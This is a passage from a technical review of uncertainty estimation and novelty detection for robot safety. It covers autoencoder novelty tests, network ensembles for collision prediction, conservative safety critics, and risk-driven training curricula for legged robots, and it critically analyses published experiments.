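The prior takes effect only when the car reaches unfamiliar surroundings, and by then it may be going too fast to stop in time. In the familiar hallways, the car routinely drove at speeds from which it could not stop within the space it had seen. If such a hallway ends in a forest, every action might leave too little room to stop. A prior that gives them all 80% would be no more use for ranking them than the 50% default. The car's success in all 25 mixed maps suggests that it usually had enough room at the transition, but the method does not guarantee this.

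*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* describes a controller that addresses this problem for robots with learned perception. The controller plans every movement so that a safe fallback remains possible if the perception model becomes unreliable. For the car, enforcing this requirement strictly would bring back the stopping rule everywhere and return the car to the conventional planner's low speeds.

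### A camera version with a separate novelty test

Richter and colleagues named the hand-made features as one of the main limitations of their method. In *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, Richter and Roy (2017) replaced the features and the stored examples with a neural network that predicts collisions from camera images. They added an autoencoder, a second network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and tries to rebuild it. An autoencoder that has learned only from familiar images should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly, so the robot treats a badly rebuilt image as novel. It then ignores the collision network and reverts to a safe prior behaviour.

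*Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning* (Chen, Yoon and Shao, 2019) describes the test in more detail. The error is the average squared difference between the pixels of the original and the rebuilt image. An image counts as novel if its error exceeds the 99th percentile of the errors on the training images, so 1% of the training images would count as novel. The share could be higher for new images of a familiar hallway, because the autoencoder was not trained on them. Conformal prediction avoids this bias by using held-out examples.

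In familiar types of environment, Richter and Roy's robot navigated 50% faster than a safe baseline. This can't be compared with the 80% from the laser-based car, because the sensors and tests were different.

The camera brought two other advantages. Richter's doctoral thesis on both systems, *Autonomous navigation in unknown environments using machine learning* (2017), explains that images contain useful information well beyond the range at which a robot can reliably measure the shape of its surroundings. The robot can also label its own training data. It can start with no training, treat everything as novel and drive cautiously while it collects images. After training on them, it can drive faster in that type of environment.

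The separate novelty test also lost the kernel formula's gradual shift from the data to the prior, which gives both equal weight at 5 effective neighbours. The autoencoder test switches at a threshold, so the car still relies fully on the network for an image just below that threshold.

The effective number of neighbours also depends on the action, because speed is one of the four features. If all the training examples were slower than 4 m/s, a plan to drive at 8 m/s would have few neighbours even in a familiar hallway. The autoencoder takes only the image as input, so it can't detect an unfamiliar speed.

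Richter and Roy chose a novelty test partly because they doubted that ensembles (covered in the next section) could efficiently give accurate uncertainty estimates for inputs very different from the training data.

### How well reconstruction error detects novelty

An autoencoder can rebuild familiar images badly and unfamiliar ones well. *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018) reports that autoencoders of various designs often accurately rebuilt images that were visibly unlike their training data. The proposed explanation is that the short list of numbers in the middle of the network can also describe images that lie far from every training example. The paper therefore adds a measure of that distance, which brings back a comparison with the training data.

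The opposite problem occurs when the autoencoder rebuilds even familiar images badly. According to Chen and colleagues, Richter and Roy acknowledged that their environments were highly structured and that pixel error would not work well with more varied images. Chen and colleagues tested the method with photos from real road driving as the familiar images and images from an indoor model-car track as the novel ones. The autoencoder blurred both sets, and its errors did not clearly separate them.

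Chen and colleagues made two changes. First, they reduced each image to the parts that most influenced the steering network, such as the edges of the road. Second, they replaced pixel error with a measure of structural similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match and near 0 for unrelated images. The average similarity was about 0.7 for 500 unused road images and almost 0 for 500 indoor images, all of which counted as novel. This was an easy test because a road and an indoor track look very different.

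Varied images could also be a problem for a robot that improves by adding new environments to its training set. As the set becomes more varied, the autoencoder has to reconstruct more kinds of image, so its error may become a weaker sign of novelty. The kernel formula is less affected, because examples from a new building don't add neighbours in distant parts of the feature space.

Other density models may do better than reconstruction. *Safe Robot Navigation via Multi-Modal Anomaly Detection* (2020) compared several novelty tests for judging whether a robot can cross outdoor terrain. The best was a normalising flow, a network that estimates how likely an input is under the training data. It reached an AUROC of over 95%.

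Unfamiliar images are often harmless, so even an accurate novelty test doesn't measure danger. McAllister, Kahn and colleagues compared a novelty rule with a collision predictor, using recordings from a real model car, in *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* (2018). They trained the predictor, a neural network, on 53,018 short drives in one building and tested it on 29,138 drives in another. Each method could request human help, which they assumed would always prevent a crash. When the car drove itself half the time, the collision predictor alone averted 85.3% of crashes. The novelty rule, which requested help whenever an image seemed unlikely under the training data, averted 23.6%. Combining the two averted 81.3%.

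Requesting help at random, half of the time, would prevent about half of the crashes, so the novelty rule did worse than chance. The images before a crash must have looked more ordinary than average, possibly because a plain wall close to the camera fills the image and is easy to model.

The test used the novelty score from a variational autoencoder, which estimates how likely an image is, to rank moments within a single unfamiliar building. It did not test Richter and Roy's complete system, which would ideally treat the whole building as novel and drive cautiously throughout. But McAllister and colleagues also found that the scores for the two buildings overlapped considerably, so a threshold could not have reliably separated the buildings.

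McAllister and colleagues instead propose using the autoencoder to convert an unfamiliar image into several familiar-looking versions, and the collision network makes a prediction for each. If the versions differ only in ceiling colour, the predictions agree and the car can continue. If an unfamiliar object becomes a wall in one version and open floor in another, the predictions disagree and the car requests help. With a single collision network, this method raised the share of averted crashes from 85.3% to 87.5% when the car drove itself half the time. When the car drove itself 90% of the time, the share rose only from 50.7% to 50.8%.

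## Ensembles of networks that make a robot slow down or avoid unfamiliar ground

A standard network has no count of the training examples near its current input. Disagreement within an ensemble can substitute for that count, because the networks should agree near the training data and disagree far from it. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, applied this idea to a drone and a model car that learned from their own crashes to avoid obstacles. Where the networks disagreed, the robot moved slowly, so that a crash would do little damage. Unlike the car with the braking rule, these robots had no hand-written fallback rule.

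### Adding disagreement to the predicted risk

The collision predictor takes a small greyscale camera image and a planned series of velocity commands. It outputs a score f, which the logistic function L(f) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ) converts into the probability of a collision during those commands. Kahn and colleagues used two techniques to get many different predictions from one dataset:

- Bootstrapping gives each network its own dataset, drawn at random from the original with replacement. Each network misses about 37% of the examples and sees some of the others more than once.
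- Dropout switches off randomly chosen units in a network. If it stays on while the robot drives, repeated runs of one network give different predictions. This costs less than training more networks, but it underestimates the uncertainty.

The planner then uses a cautious collision probability,

P̃ = L(mean(f) + λ · sd(f)),

where the mean and standard deviation cover all the predictions, and λ sets how much disagreement counts. With λ = 1, three networks with the same mean score can give very different results:

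| | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | P̃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks agree | −4.1, −4.0, −3.9 | −4 | 0.1 | 2% |
| Networks disagree | −8, −4, 0 | −4 | 4 | 50% |

Kahn and colleagues add the spread before applying the logistic function, because that function shrinks differences near 0% and 100%. For example, scores of −12, −8 and −4 all correspond to probabilities below 2%. With λ = 2, adding the spread of those probabilities to their mean gives about 3%, while adding the spread of the scores to their mean and then applying the function gives 50%.

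The cost of a plan is

cost = C_task + P̃ · c · v²,

where C_task penalises departures from the desired speed, v is the planned speed and c is a weight. Suppose the desired speed is 1.6 m/s, the task cost is 1.6 − v, and c is 1. If P̃ is 2% at every speed, the full 1.6 m/s costs least. If P̃ is 50%, the best speed is 1.0 m/s, and if it is 98%, about 0.5 m/s.

Unlike in the kernel planner, a collision probability that rises equally for every action changes which action is selected here, because the risk is multiplied by the speed.

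### Crashes during training

The simulated drone had to fly forward at 0.5 m/s in a space with a single pillar. It used 50 networks and learned over 20 rounds of 20 flights. With λ = 0, it approached the desired speed but crashed at high speed while learning. Positive values of λ made the crashes slower, but large values also slowed its learning, and with the largest ones it never reached its best performance.

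Kahn and colleagues tested whether the drone crashed more gently only because it was more cautious overall, by replacing the disagreement term with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made training no safer and made the drone worse at its task. A constant of 100 made training much safer, but the drone performed far worse. Raising the collision weight c did not help either. These results are good evidence that the networks' disagreement contained useful information about where the drone was.

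The real drone, a Parrot Bebop 2, had to fly around one obstacle at 1.6 m/s. It used only five networks because it had to compute its predictions in real time. A human pilot took over before imminent crashes, and each takeover counted as a collision. With λ = 2, the drone had substantially fewer collisions than with λ = 0, especially at high speed. It also took longer to approach the desired speed, and its final performance was below the best possible. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the uncertainty estimates may have been too high, which would keep a robot too cautious.

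For the model car, λ = 1 led to 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 m/s during training, but this is weak evidence because there were only two training runs per setting. Once trained, the car avoided collisions in almost 70% of its runs with or without the disagreement term.

The networks learn from recorded collisions, so P̃ predicts failure. The disagreement term measures missing data, and none of these experiments tested whether it predicted collisions by itself. It is also a rough measure with only five networks, because the standard deviation of five scores is typically off by about a third if the scores follow a normal distribution.

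### Steering away from pedestrians

Lütjens, Everett and How (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, adapted the method to a simulated vehicle that has to avoid a pedestrian. Five recurrent networks, with 20 dropout runs each, give 100 collision probabilities for each of 11 possible headings. After training, the planner picks the heading with the lowest

cost = 200 · Var(P) + 25 · mean(P) + 2 · (time to goal).

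The variance of a probability can't exceed about 0.25, so uncertainty adds at most 50 to the cost, while a predicted collision adds at most 25. Slowing down is not always safe, for instance on a highway, so Lütjens and colleagues did not multiply the uncertainty by speed. Their vehicle steers away from uncertain headings instead.

The test scenarios degraded the vehicle's view of the pedestrian in ways that never occurred in training. The variance, summed over the 11 headings, was 0.36 in familiar conditions and between 0.82 and 2.41 in the four unfamiliar ones. In three of the four, the vehicle had fewer collisions than a version without the variance term. In the fourth, where the simulator randomly dropped observations, the two versions had about the same number of collisions, even though the variance was 1.93.

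The method also missed a change in how pedestrians behave. Lütjens and colleagues trained the vehicle with pedestrians who cooperate to avoid collisions, then tested it with pedestrians who don't, and the uncertainty did not rise significantly. One of their explanations is that cooperative pedestrians also walk in a straight line when they are far away, so the observations were not new to the networks. This would be a concept shift, in which familiar observations come with a new danger. The variance would miss it because it detects unfamiliar observations.

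### Why networks can agree and all be wrong

The members of an ensemble are often similar. *On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning* (2021) describes five networks that predict where a person will go and raise an alarm when they disagree. The networks have the same structure and training data, and differ only in their initial weights and the order of the training examples. If their structure causes an error far from the data, all five will make it. Bootstrapping doesn't solve this problem, because resampling a dataset of walks on dry floors adds no examples of walks on ice.

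Rocha and colleagues compared ensembles' disagreement with their error on the curve 1/r², where r is the distance from a centre. Outside the range of distances in the training data, an ensemble of ReLU networks had an average error of 2.42, but its disagreement was only 9% as large. Every network had continued the curve in a straight line in the same direction. On a wave-like function, the disagreement of a six-network ensemble was 23% to 24% of its error.

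A similar agreement could make Kahn and colleagues' formula give a lower risk far from the data. As shown earlier, the score of a ReLU network eventually changes linearly with distance. Suppose three networks all give a score of −3.9 at the edge of the data, and their scores then fall by 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 per unit of distance. After 10 units, the mean is −8.9 and the standard deviation is 1. With λ = 1, the cautious collision probability has fallen from 2% to 0.04%, even though the networks disagree more. The probability would rise with distance only if λ were above 5, which is the average rate of fall divided by the standard deviation of the rates.

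Disagreement could also shrink as inputs get further from the training data, if the networks' predictions drift towards the single value that best fits that data. This value is nearly the same for networks trained on the same data, so they could all predict a 2% risk because the input is unfamiliar.

One remedy is to train the networks to disagree. *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (2020) adds unlabelled examples to the training data and gives them a different made-up label for each network. According to the paper, its disagreement score can make novelty detection worse when applied to ordinary ensembles, which are not trained to disagree.

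### Critics trained to disagree about a walking robot

*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues, 2025) presents UARL, which trains walking robots using an ensemble of value functions, called critics, that learn to disagree in unfamiliar conditions. The policy learns in simulations whose physics vary within a range, such as an added body mass between −1 and 1 kg. UARL also collects "repulsive" data from simulations with a somewhat wider range.

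On ordinary data, each critic learns to match a target,

y = r + γQ(s′, a′),

which is the reward just received plus the critic's own estimate for the next state, discounted by γ. On repulsive data, UARL adds the penalty

exp(−(Q(s, a) − y)² / 2δ²).

The penalty is 1 when the critic matches its target and close to 0 when it differs from it. With δ = 0.01, the value Danesh and colleagues chose, a difference of 0.03 reduces the penalty to about 1%. Training therefore pushes every critic away from its target on the repulsive data. The penalty doesn't compare the critics with each other, so in principle they could all move in the same direction, and testing is needed to see whether they disagree in practice.

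Danesh and colleagues tested this on a simulated ANYmal, a four-legged robot, using two critics. They compared UARL with plain PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement-learning method without the penalty. One test used an added mass outside the training range, and the other used a floor more slippery than any in training. An alarm went off when the critics' variance exceeded a threshold set from familiar runs.

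With UARL, the variance clearly separated familiar from unfamiliar runs in both tests, whereas with plain PPO the two groups overlapped heavily. Both robots earned almost the same walking reward, so the penalty did not make the robot walk worse. But the repulsive data also came from masses and floors just outside the training range. The critics had therefore been trained to disagree about the same kinds of change they were tested on, and the tests don't show whether they would also disagree about a jammed joint.

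UARL's variance indicates unfamiliar physics, but its link to failure is less certain. In tests on a simulated four-legged "Ant" with altered masses, the variance decreased over three phases of training while the reward rose. Training on a wider range of masses could have caused both changes, so the result does not show that variance rises before the robot falls when the policy is fixed.

On the real ANYmal, Danesh and colleagues used the critics' variance to decide whether a policy was ready for the robot. They recorded ten runs with a safe default controller. On this data, the variance was too high for a policy trained with −1 to 1 kg of added mass, so they widened the range to −3 to 3 kg and continued training. The new policy passed the check and then carried a 3 kg payload in 60-second trials on concrete, carpet and terrazzo without a failure. The trials they describe used only the policy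 that passed, so it is unknown whether the rejected one would have fallen, though Danesh and colleagues call its rejection correct.

### Uncertainty about where the feet will land

*Task-Conditioned Uncertainty Costmaps for Legged Locomotion* (Singh, Aluckal and colleagues, 2026) uses an ensemble to predict the future positions of a four-legged robot's feet from a grid of terrain heights and the commanded velocity. Velocity matters because a robot may cross a board safely at low speed but stumble on it at high speed. Three networks, each run 20 times with dropout, give 60 predictions. Where the predictions vary, the method raises the cost of the ground around the predicted foothold, and the planner looks for another route.

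Singh and colleagues also add a loss term that ties uncertainty to error by favoring predictions that vary more on examples with larger foothold errors. But all the training data come from flat ground at constant speeds, so the networks must extrapolate this relationship to rough terrain.

In simulations of wavy, stepped and spiked ground, the foothold error was 2 to 10 cm larger in the regions that the method marked as unfamiliar than in the others. In nine runs of a real Unitree Go1 over boards and a ramp, the error was larger in the marked regions in only three runs, equal in two and smaller in four. The researchers also set the number of marked regions to the number of terrain changes in each test, which a robot in an unknown place would not know.

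Singh and colleagues tested the planner in ten simulations on mixed terrain. They calculated the robot's stability from the predicted footholds and again from the actual ones, then measured the difference. The average difference was 37% smaller than for a planner that only avoided tall obstacles, but much of this reduction comes from a single run in which the obstacle planner did extremely badly. Without that run, the reduction is about 22%. A planner that avoided rough ground did better than the uncertainty planner in two of the ten runs.

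These figures show that the robot chose ground where its predictions were more accurate. They do not measure how often it fell, and a robot could accurately predict that it is about to become unstable. The uncertainty therefore predicts foothold error, at least in simulation, but is only an indirect sign of failure.

### One network that outputs its own uncertainty

*Experience-Driven Continual Learning of Terrain Traversability for Quadruped Robots* (Bricarello, Soares and colleagues, 2026) replaces the ensemble with a single network on a Unitree Go2. The network uses camera images to predict five properties of a future footstep, including how far the foot will slip and how much energy the robot will use. After each footstep, the robot measures these properties and can use the measurements as new training data.

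The network uses evidential regression. For each property, it outputs four numbers: γ is the prediction, and ν, α and β determine the two kinds of uncertainty,

aleatoric variance = β/(α − 1),

epistemic variance = β/(ν(α − 1)).

The epistemic variance is the aleatoric variance divided by ν, which acts like a number of observations. If the aleatoric variance is 1, the epistemic variance is 0.01 for ν = 100 and 10 for ν = 0.1. The kernel formula's effective number of neighbours has a similar role, but it comes from stored examples, whereas ν is an output of the network and could be too high on ground the network has never seen.

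Kahn and colleagues had already raised this objection to networks that output their own variance. Such a network learns its variance only from the training examples, so the variance isn't guaranteed to be high on inputs unlike them. They expected the variance to reflect noise in the data rather than gaps in what the network had learned.

Bricarello and colleagues convert each property into a score that normally ranges from 0 to 1, with higher scores for better ground. They then subtract 0.15 times the standard deviation. This penalty is mild, since the standard deviation would have to be 2, twice the normal range, to lower a score from 0.8 to 0.5.

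The network's uncertainty was tested on new footsteps from the same types of terrain as its training data. On the real robot, intervals meant to contain 80% of the measured values contained between 71% and 85%, depending on the property. This test combined both kinds of uncertainty and did not check whether the epistemic part rises on a new surface. In simulation, the robot reached its goal in all five navigation trials with a fixed network and in all five with one that kept learning, so these trials could not show whether the uncertainty predicts failures.

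Bricarello and colleagues describe unfamiliarity and poor traversability as "related but distinct". Their robot deals with unfamiliar ground mainly by learning about it. A newly trained network replaces the current one only if it predicts recent footsteps better and loses almost no accuracy on older ones. In tests on grass and foam, this rule reduced a measure of forgetting by 23%, with about the same improvement on the new surfaces.

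In *PROOF*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) include examples of bad input when training a similar network. Their Go2 uses a depth camera to see the terrain ahead, and the network estimates the terrain features along with their variance. A second output, the gate, takes this variance as one of its inputs and learns to recognise images that the researchers deliberately corrupted. When the gate closes, the robot ignores the camera and walks using only its joint and body sensors, as it has also been trained to do.

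Wang and colleagues tested the robot in simulation on five types of terrain, with stronger versions of the corruption used in training. It crossed 95% to 100% of the terrain segments, depending on the type. Without the variance and the gate, it crossed 73% to 96%, and without training for the fallback, it crossed none. The variance and the gate therefore prevented some failures, but most of the benefit came from the fallback. The comparison removed the variance and the gate together, so it doesn't isolate the variance's contribution.

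The variance also rose when the camera worked normally, for instance when the robot jumped over a gap and could no longer see its edge. Wang and colleagues say the variance is neither a calibrated estimate of error nor the probability that an image is corrupted. On the real robot, the system coped with all the visual disturbances they tried except strong motion blur on stairs, where the robot succeeded in three of five trials at 0.5 m/s and two of five at 1 m/s.

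## Safety critics trained to overestimate failure

Pessimistic training adds caution while a network is learning to predict failure, whereas an ensemble adds it when the robot uses the predictor, by raising the predicted risk where the networks disagree. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained a network to overestimate the failure probability of actions that are rare in its data, so that robots would fail less often while learning a task. In five simulated tasks, their robots failed up to 50% less often than with earlier methods.

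### Learning a failure probability from a yes-or-no signal

A safety critic is a network trained by reinforcement learning to predict the probability or cost of future failure from a state and an action. Its only label is a signal I(s), which is 1 if the robot has failed in state s and 0 if not. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained a plain safety critic to satisfy

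Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)],

where s′ is the next state, a′ is the policy's next action, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. Suppose a robot is certain to fall. With γ = 0.7, the correct estimate is 100% at the fall, 70% one step earlier, 49% two steps earlier and 34% three steps earlier. Training uses single recorded steps, and repeated updates carry the information about a fall further back in time.

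The discount replaces the fixed horizon H. By default, Srinivasan and colleagues used a discount of 0.7 and an alarm threshold of 10%. If a fall is certain to happen seven steps ahead, the estimate is 0.7⁷, or 8%. This is below the threshold, so even a perfect critic would allow the action that leads to the fall. Bharadhwaj and colleagues used a discount of 0.99, which raises the estimate for the same fall to 93%.

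Srinivasan and colleagues trained the critic on an easier task in which failures were acceptable. The robot then used it to reject risky actions while learning a harder task. A simulated four-legged Minitaur first learned to walk at 0.3 m/s, then at 0.4 m/s. It fell about 5% of the time in the second phase, while a robot without the critic fell about three times as often.

The paper's safety proof assumes that the first training phase covers every state and action in the second, and the paper leaves out-of-distribution inputs to future work. Such inputs can corrupt training because each training target includes the critic's estimate for the next action. If the policy proposes an untried next action and the critic wrongly estimates a 0% chance of failure, the target for the preceding action will also be too low.

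### The extra loss term

Bharadhwaj and colleagues added a term to the loss that pushes estimates up for the policy's actions and down for recorded ones:

loss = α · (E_data[Q(s, a)] − E_policy[Q(s, a)]) + ½ · E_data[(Q(s, a) − y)²].

Here y is the training target from the equation above, without the extra pessimism. Both averages in the first term use states from the stored data. E_data uses the actions the robot took in those states, and E_policy uses actions the current policy proposes there. The weight α sets the strength of the pessimism.

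The term comes from conservative Q-learning (CQL), a method for learning from recorded data, but has the opposite sign. In CQL, Q predicts reward, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the method lowers Q for actions that the data do not support. This makes a reward-seeking policy less likely to choose an untried action because its Q is too high. In a safety critic, Q predicts failure and the robot prefers the action with the lowest Q, so the term raises Q to make untried actions less attractive.

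Suppose a walking robot's data contain a short step in some state, and its policy now proposes a long step that it has never tried there. The critic gives the short step a 10% chance of failure, which equals its target, and the long step 5%. With α = 0.5, as in the experiments, and a learning rate of 0.1, one update changes the estimates as follows, if they can move independently:

| Action | Before | Slope of the loss | After |
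|---|---|---|---|
| Short step (seen) | 10% | +0.5 | 5% |
| Long step (unseen) | 5% | −0.5 | 10% |

The robot now prefers the short step. Without the extra term, neither estimate would have changed, and it would have preferred the untried long step. In later updates, the squared error limits any further fall in the short step's estimate, but the long step's estimate can keep rising until it reaches the cap of 1, because nothing in the loss counteracts the increase.

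The term therefore doesn't make every estimate too high. If an action makes up a share β of the recorded actions in a state and a share π of the policy's proposals, the two parts of the loss balance at

Q = y + α(π/β − 1).

Suppose 80% of the recorded steps are short and 20% are long, the policy proposes each half of the time, and both have a target of 10%. With α = 0.05, the estimate settles at 8.1% for the short step and 17.5% for the long one. The average over the policy's proposals is 12.8%, which is too high, but the estimate for the short step is too low. The long step gets a higher estimate because it is rare in the data, whether or not it is dangerous.

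### Choosing actions and bounding failures

The robot samples up to 100 actions from its policy and looks for one whose estimate is below a threshold,

ε = (1 − γ)(χ − V),

where χ is the allowed failure probability per episode and V is the failure rate in the previous round of training. If χ is 5% and V is 2%, the threshold is only 0.03%. If V is above χ, the threshold is negative, and no probability can meet it. When no action passes, the robot takes the one with the lowest estimate. As with the car's planner, raising every estimate equally in an unfamiliar state would not change that choice.

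Bharadhwaj and colleagues also train the policy to keep its average estimate below χ, and they limit how much it can change in one update. They prove that, with high probability, the failure probability of each new policy is at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C/(1 − γ)².

The term ζ is the error in the measured failure rate, which shrinks as the robot records more data, and Δ is the critic's average overestimate. The term δ is the limit on each policy change, and ε_C is the largest average effect that the new policy's actions have on the failure probability in any state. A larger overestimate lowers the bound, while larger policy changes raise it.

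The proof assumes that every action the robot takes meets the threshold, which is false whenever the robot takes the best of 100 rejected actions. It also assumes that the critic overestimates by Δ on average, although a network's errors are large early in training.

The bound is also very loose. Its last term is about 2,800 with the experiments' settings (δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99) and the paper's worst-case ε_C of 2, while no probability can exceed 1. The overestimate Δ would have to exceed 28 to cancel that term, but the critic's estimates are at most 1. In this worst case, the theorem guarantees nothing about these robots, so the evidence has to come from the experiments.

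### Five simulated tasks

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five tasks, each with its own definition of failure:

- A point-shaped agent crosses a maze and fails if it spends too long in traps.
- A simulated car does the same with more complex steering.
- A robot arm pushes an upright block to a goal and fails if the block topples.
- The arm pushes a block and fails if the block leaves a marked area.
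- A four-legged Laikago learns to walk as fast as possible and fails if it falls. It starts with a policy that can already stand.

The experiments compared the pessimistic critic with ordinary reinforcement learning, the same method with a penalty of 10 for each failure, constrained policy optimisation (which limits the expected cost of failures), and a safety critic that used an ensemble of 20 networks instead of the extra loss term. The pessimistic critic led to clearly fewer failures during training, and the robots earned about as much task reward as with the other methods, or more. Constrained policy optimisation and the ensemble also brought failures close to zero, but later in training. The 50% reduction in failures is the largest over earlier methods, not the average. Each result combines four training runs.

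A lower χ led to fewer failures but slower learning. Even with χ = 0, the robots failed quite often at first, because the critic had not yet learned which actions were dangerous. Starting the car with 1,000 labelled examples of safe and unsafe positions reduced its failures considerably.

It is less clear how much the pessimism contributed, because no baseline used the same critic without the extra term. Performance was also nearly the same with α set to 0.05, 0.5 and 5, a hundredfold range. Comparing the Laikago with Srinivasan and colleagues' Minitaur would not settle the question, because the robots, tasks and training procedures all differ.

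### Unfamiliar actions and unfamiliar states

The extra term uses only states from the stored data. It can raise the failure estimate for an untried long step on a dry floor, but if the robot has never walked on ice, the term never trains the critic there. The estimate on ice then depends on how the network extrapolates. If the network carries over what it learned on the dry floor, it could give a familiar short step a low estimate on ice, because the term pushed down estimates for familiar actions.

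Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression*, found the corresponding weakness in CQL for rewards. They trained a simulated running robot with CQL on recorded data, and it tended to drift into states outside the data, some with extremely low value. Disturbances such as wind or a push can also move a robot into such states, even if it takes no unfamiliar action. They address this by adding noise to recorded states and training the policy to return from these noisy states to recorded states with high value.

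Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, instead move the pessimism from actions to states. A control barrier function gives each state a safety score, positive for safe states and negative for unsafe ones. A filter changes the robot's actions when the score would fall too fast. For each recorded safe state, Tabbara and Sibai sample random actions, use a learned model to predict the next states, and add the penalty

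τ · ln Σ exp(B(x′)/τ),

where B(x′) is the score of a predicted next state x′. For small τ, this is close to the highest of those scores, so training lowers any high score that the data do not support. A recorded safe state keeps a high score because another part of the loss requires it.

Tabbara and Sibai also stop this term from raising the scores of recorded next states, because letting it do so generally gave worse results. Bharadhwaj and colleagues keep the equivalent part of their loss, which lowers the estimated failure probability of recorded actions.

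In four simulated environments, including a hopping and a swimming robot, Tabbara and Sibai's filter avoided both unsafe and unfamiliar states better than earlier methods, with little effect on the task. But its training covers only states one predicted action away from the data. If the robot ends up much further away, for instance after a hard shove, the filter again has to extrapolate.

### When pessimism blocks learning

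Early in training, Srinivasan and colleagues' plain critic predicted that most actions would fail, so the robot rejected safe actions that would have earned reward. The researchers computed the critic's training targets with actions from the unrestricted policy, because the problem could have persisted if the targets had also assumed a policy restricted by the critic's predictions. In another task, a simulated hand rotating a cube dropped it less often with the critic than with any other method, but performed worse than a hand without the critic.

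Bharadhwaj and colleagues warn that if α is far too large, no action will meet the safety threshold and the robot will stop acting. The limit of 100 samples prevents this, but it means the robot sometimes takes an action that does not meet the threshold.

Later versions of CQL try to apply less pessimism where it isn't needed. In *Strategically Conservative Q-Learning*, Shimizu, Levine and colleagues (2024) distinguish unfamiliar actions whose value is easy to estimate from those whose value is hard to estimate, which makes the estimates less pessimistic overall. They tested the method on rewards, not failure probabilities.

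Learned critics can still miss dangerous actions. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) tested a critic on the actions the trained policies took and found that the critic classified a non-negligible share of the unsafe actions as safe.

### A critic that averages its worst predictions

Ju and colleagues, who simulated a four-legged Unitree Go2, use an ensemble instead of an extra loss term to make their critic pessimistic. Their receding-horizon critic predicts whether the robot will stay up for the next H steps. This window moves forward with the robot, so the critic needs no discount on the failure probability.

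Five networks each predict the probability of failure, and the critic averages the two highest predictions. If the networks predict 5%, 10%, 10%, 40% and 60%, the critic returns 50%, while the plain average is 25%. This average of the highest predictions is called conditional value at risk (CVaR).

A filter then makes a small change to the policy's action if predicted safety would otherwise fall too fast:

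change = a · shortfall / (‖a‖² + σ²/λ).

The vector a is the direction of change in the action that raises predicted safety fastest, and the shortfall is how far the proposed action misses the safety requirement. σ is the standard deviation of the networks' predictions, and λ is 1,000. Disagreement among the networks raises the predicted risk through the two worst predictions, but it also makes the filter's correction smaller. Because λ is so large, the correction shrinks only slightly unless the action barely affects predicted safety.

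Ju and colleagues compared this system with plain PPO, trained under randomly varied physics, and with PPO plus a learned control barrier function. In the noise test, they added random errors to the robot's actions with a standard deviation of half the full action range. In the push test, they suddenly changed the speeds of the robot's body and joints by up to twice as much as in training. They varied how often these disturbances occurred, on both flat and uneven ground.

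Plain PPO's success rate collapsed even under rare action noise. Both filters kept it much higher, and the receding-horizon critic did best, especially under frequent noise. Under pushes, success fell more gradually for all three systems, but they ranked in the same order. These tests were all in simulation.

The results are good evidence that the filter prevented falls, since plain PPO had no filter. They don't isolate the effect of the worst-tail average, because the barrier function lacked both that average and the longer horizon. The success rate of Ju and colleagues' system fell more under strong disturbances when the horizon was one step, so the longer horizon explains at least part of the improvement.

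They also trained a fall predictor in the style of SafeFall, a system for humanoids, and compared its warnings with their critic's in the push test:

| Measure | Ground | Receding-horizon critic | SafeFall-style predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe episodes classified as safe | Flat | 8.0% | 16.8% |
| | Uneven | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| Safe episodes classified as unsafe | Flat | 7.4% | 1.6% |
| | Uneven | 6.1% | 1.3% |
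| Average lead time | Flat | 0.60 s | 0.24 s |
| | Uneven | 0.50 s | 0.34 s |

The critic missed fewer failures and warned earlier, but its false-alarm rate was more than four times as high. The error rates may be unreliable, because they don't match the accuracies that Ju and colleagues report for the same test. On flat ground, error rates of 8.0% and 7.4% should give an accuracy of at least 92%, but the reported accuracy is 62%.

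Some false alarms came from a version of the critic that used a simulator to predict the robot's next state. On uneven ground with strong pushes, its safety estimate for the predicted state once dropped to about 50%, while the estimate for the state the robot actually reached stayed close to 100%, so the filter changed the robot's actions unnecessarily. The main version avoids this error by taking the action as an input and learning its effects from recorded data.

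### Using predicted risk to choose what to practise

A false alarm does less harm if the critic selects training conditions instead of blocking actions. In *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion*, Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues (2026) give a four-legged ANYmal robot more practice on terrain where their critic predicts high safety costs, such as excessive tilt or collisions of the lower legs. If the critic is too pessimistic about some terrain, the robot merely practises there more than necessary.

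Their critic predicts 32 evenly spaced quantiles of the future cost and averages the highest two. Ju and colleagues also use a worst-tail average, but over networks rather than possible outcomes. The average of the two quantiles estimates how badly a situation could turn out according to the data, and nothing in the critic's training makes this estimate rise where data are missing.

On a simulated mix of terrain weighted towards difficult ground, the failure rate was 4.8%, compared with 6.2% for the strongest alternative, which chose terrain by how quickly the robot's performance was changing. On a real ANYmal, the lower legs collided 63% less often than with that alternative, and collisions decreased in each of three matched pairs of training runs.

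## Alarms for unexpected motion on a quadruped and a humanoid

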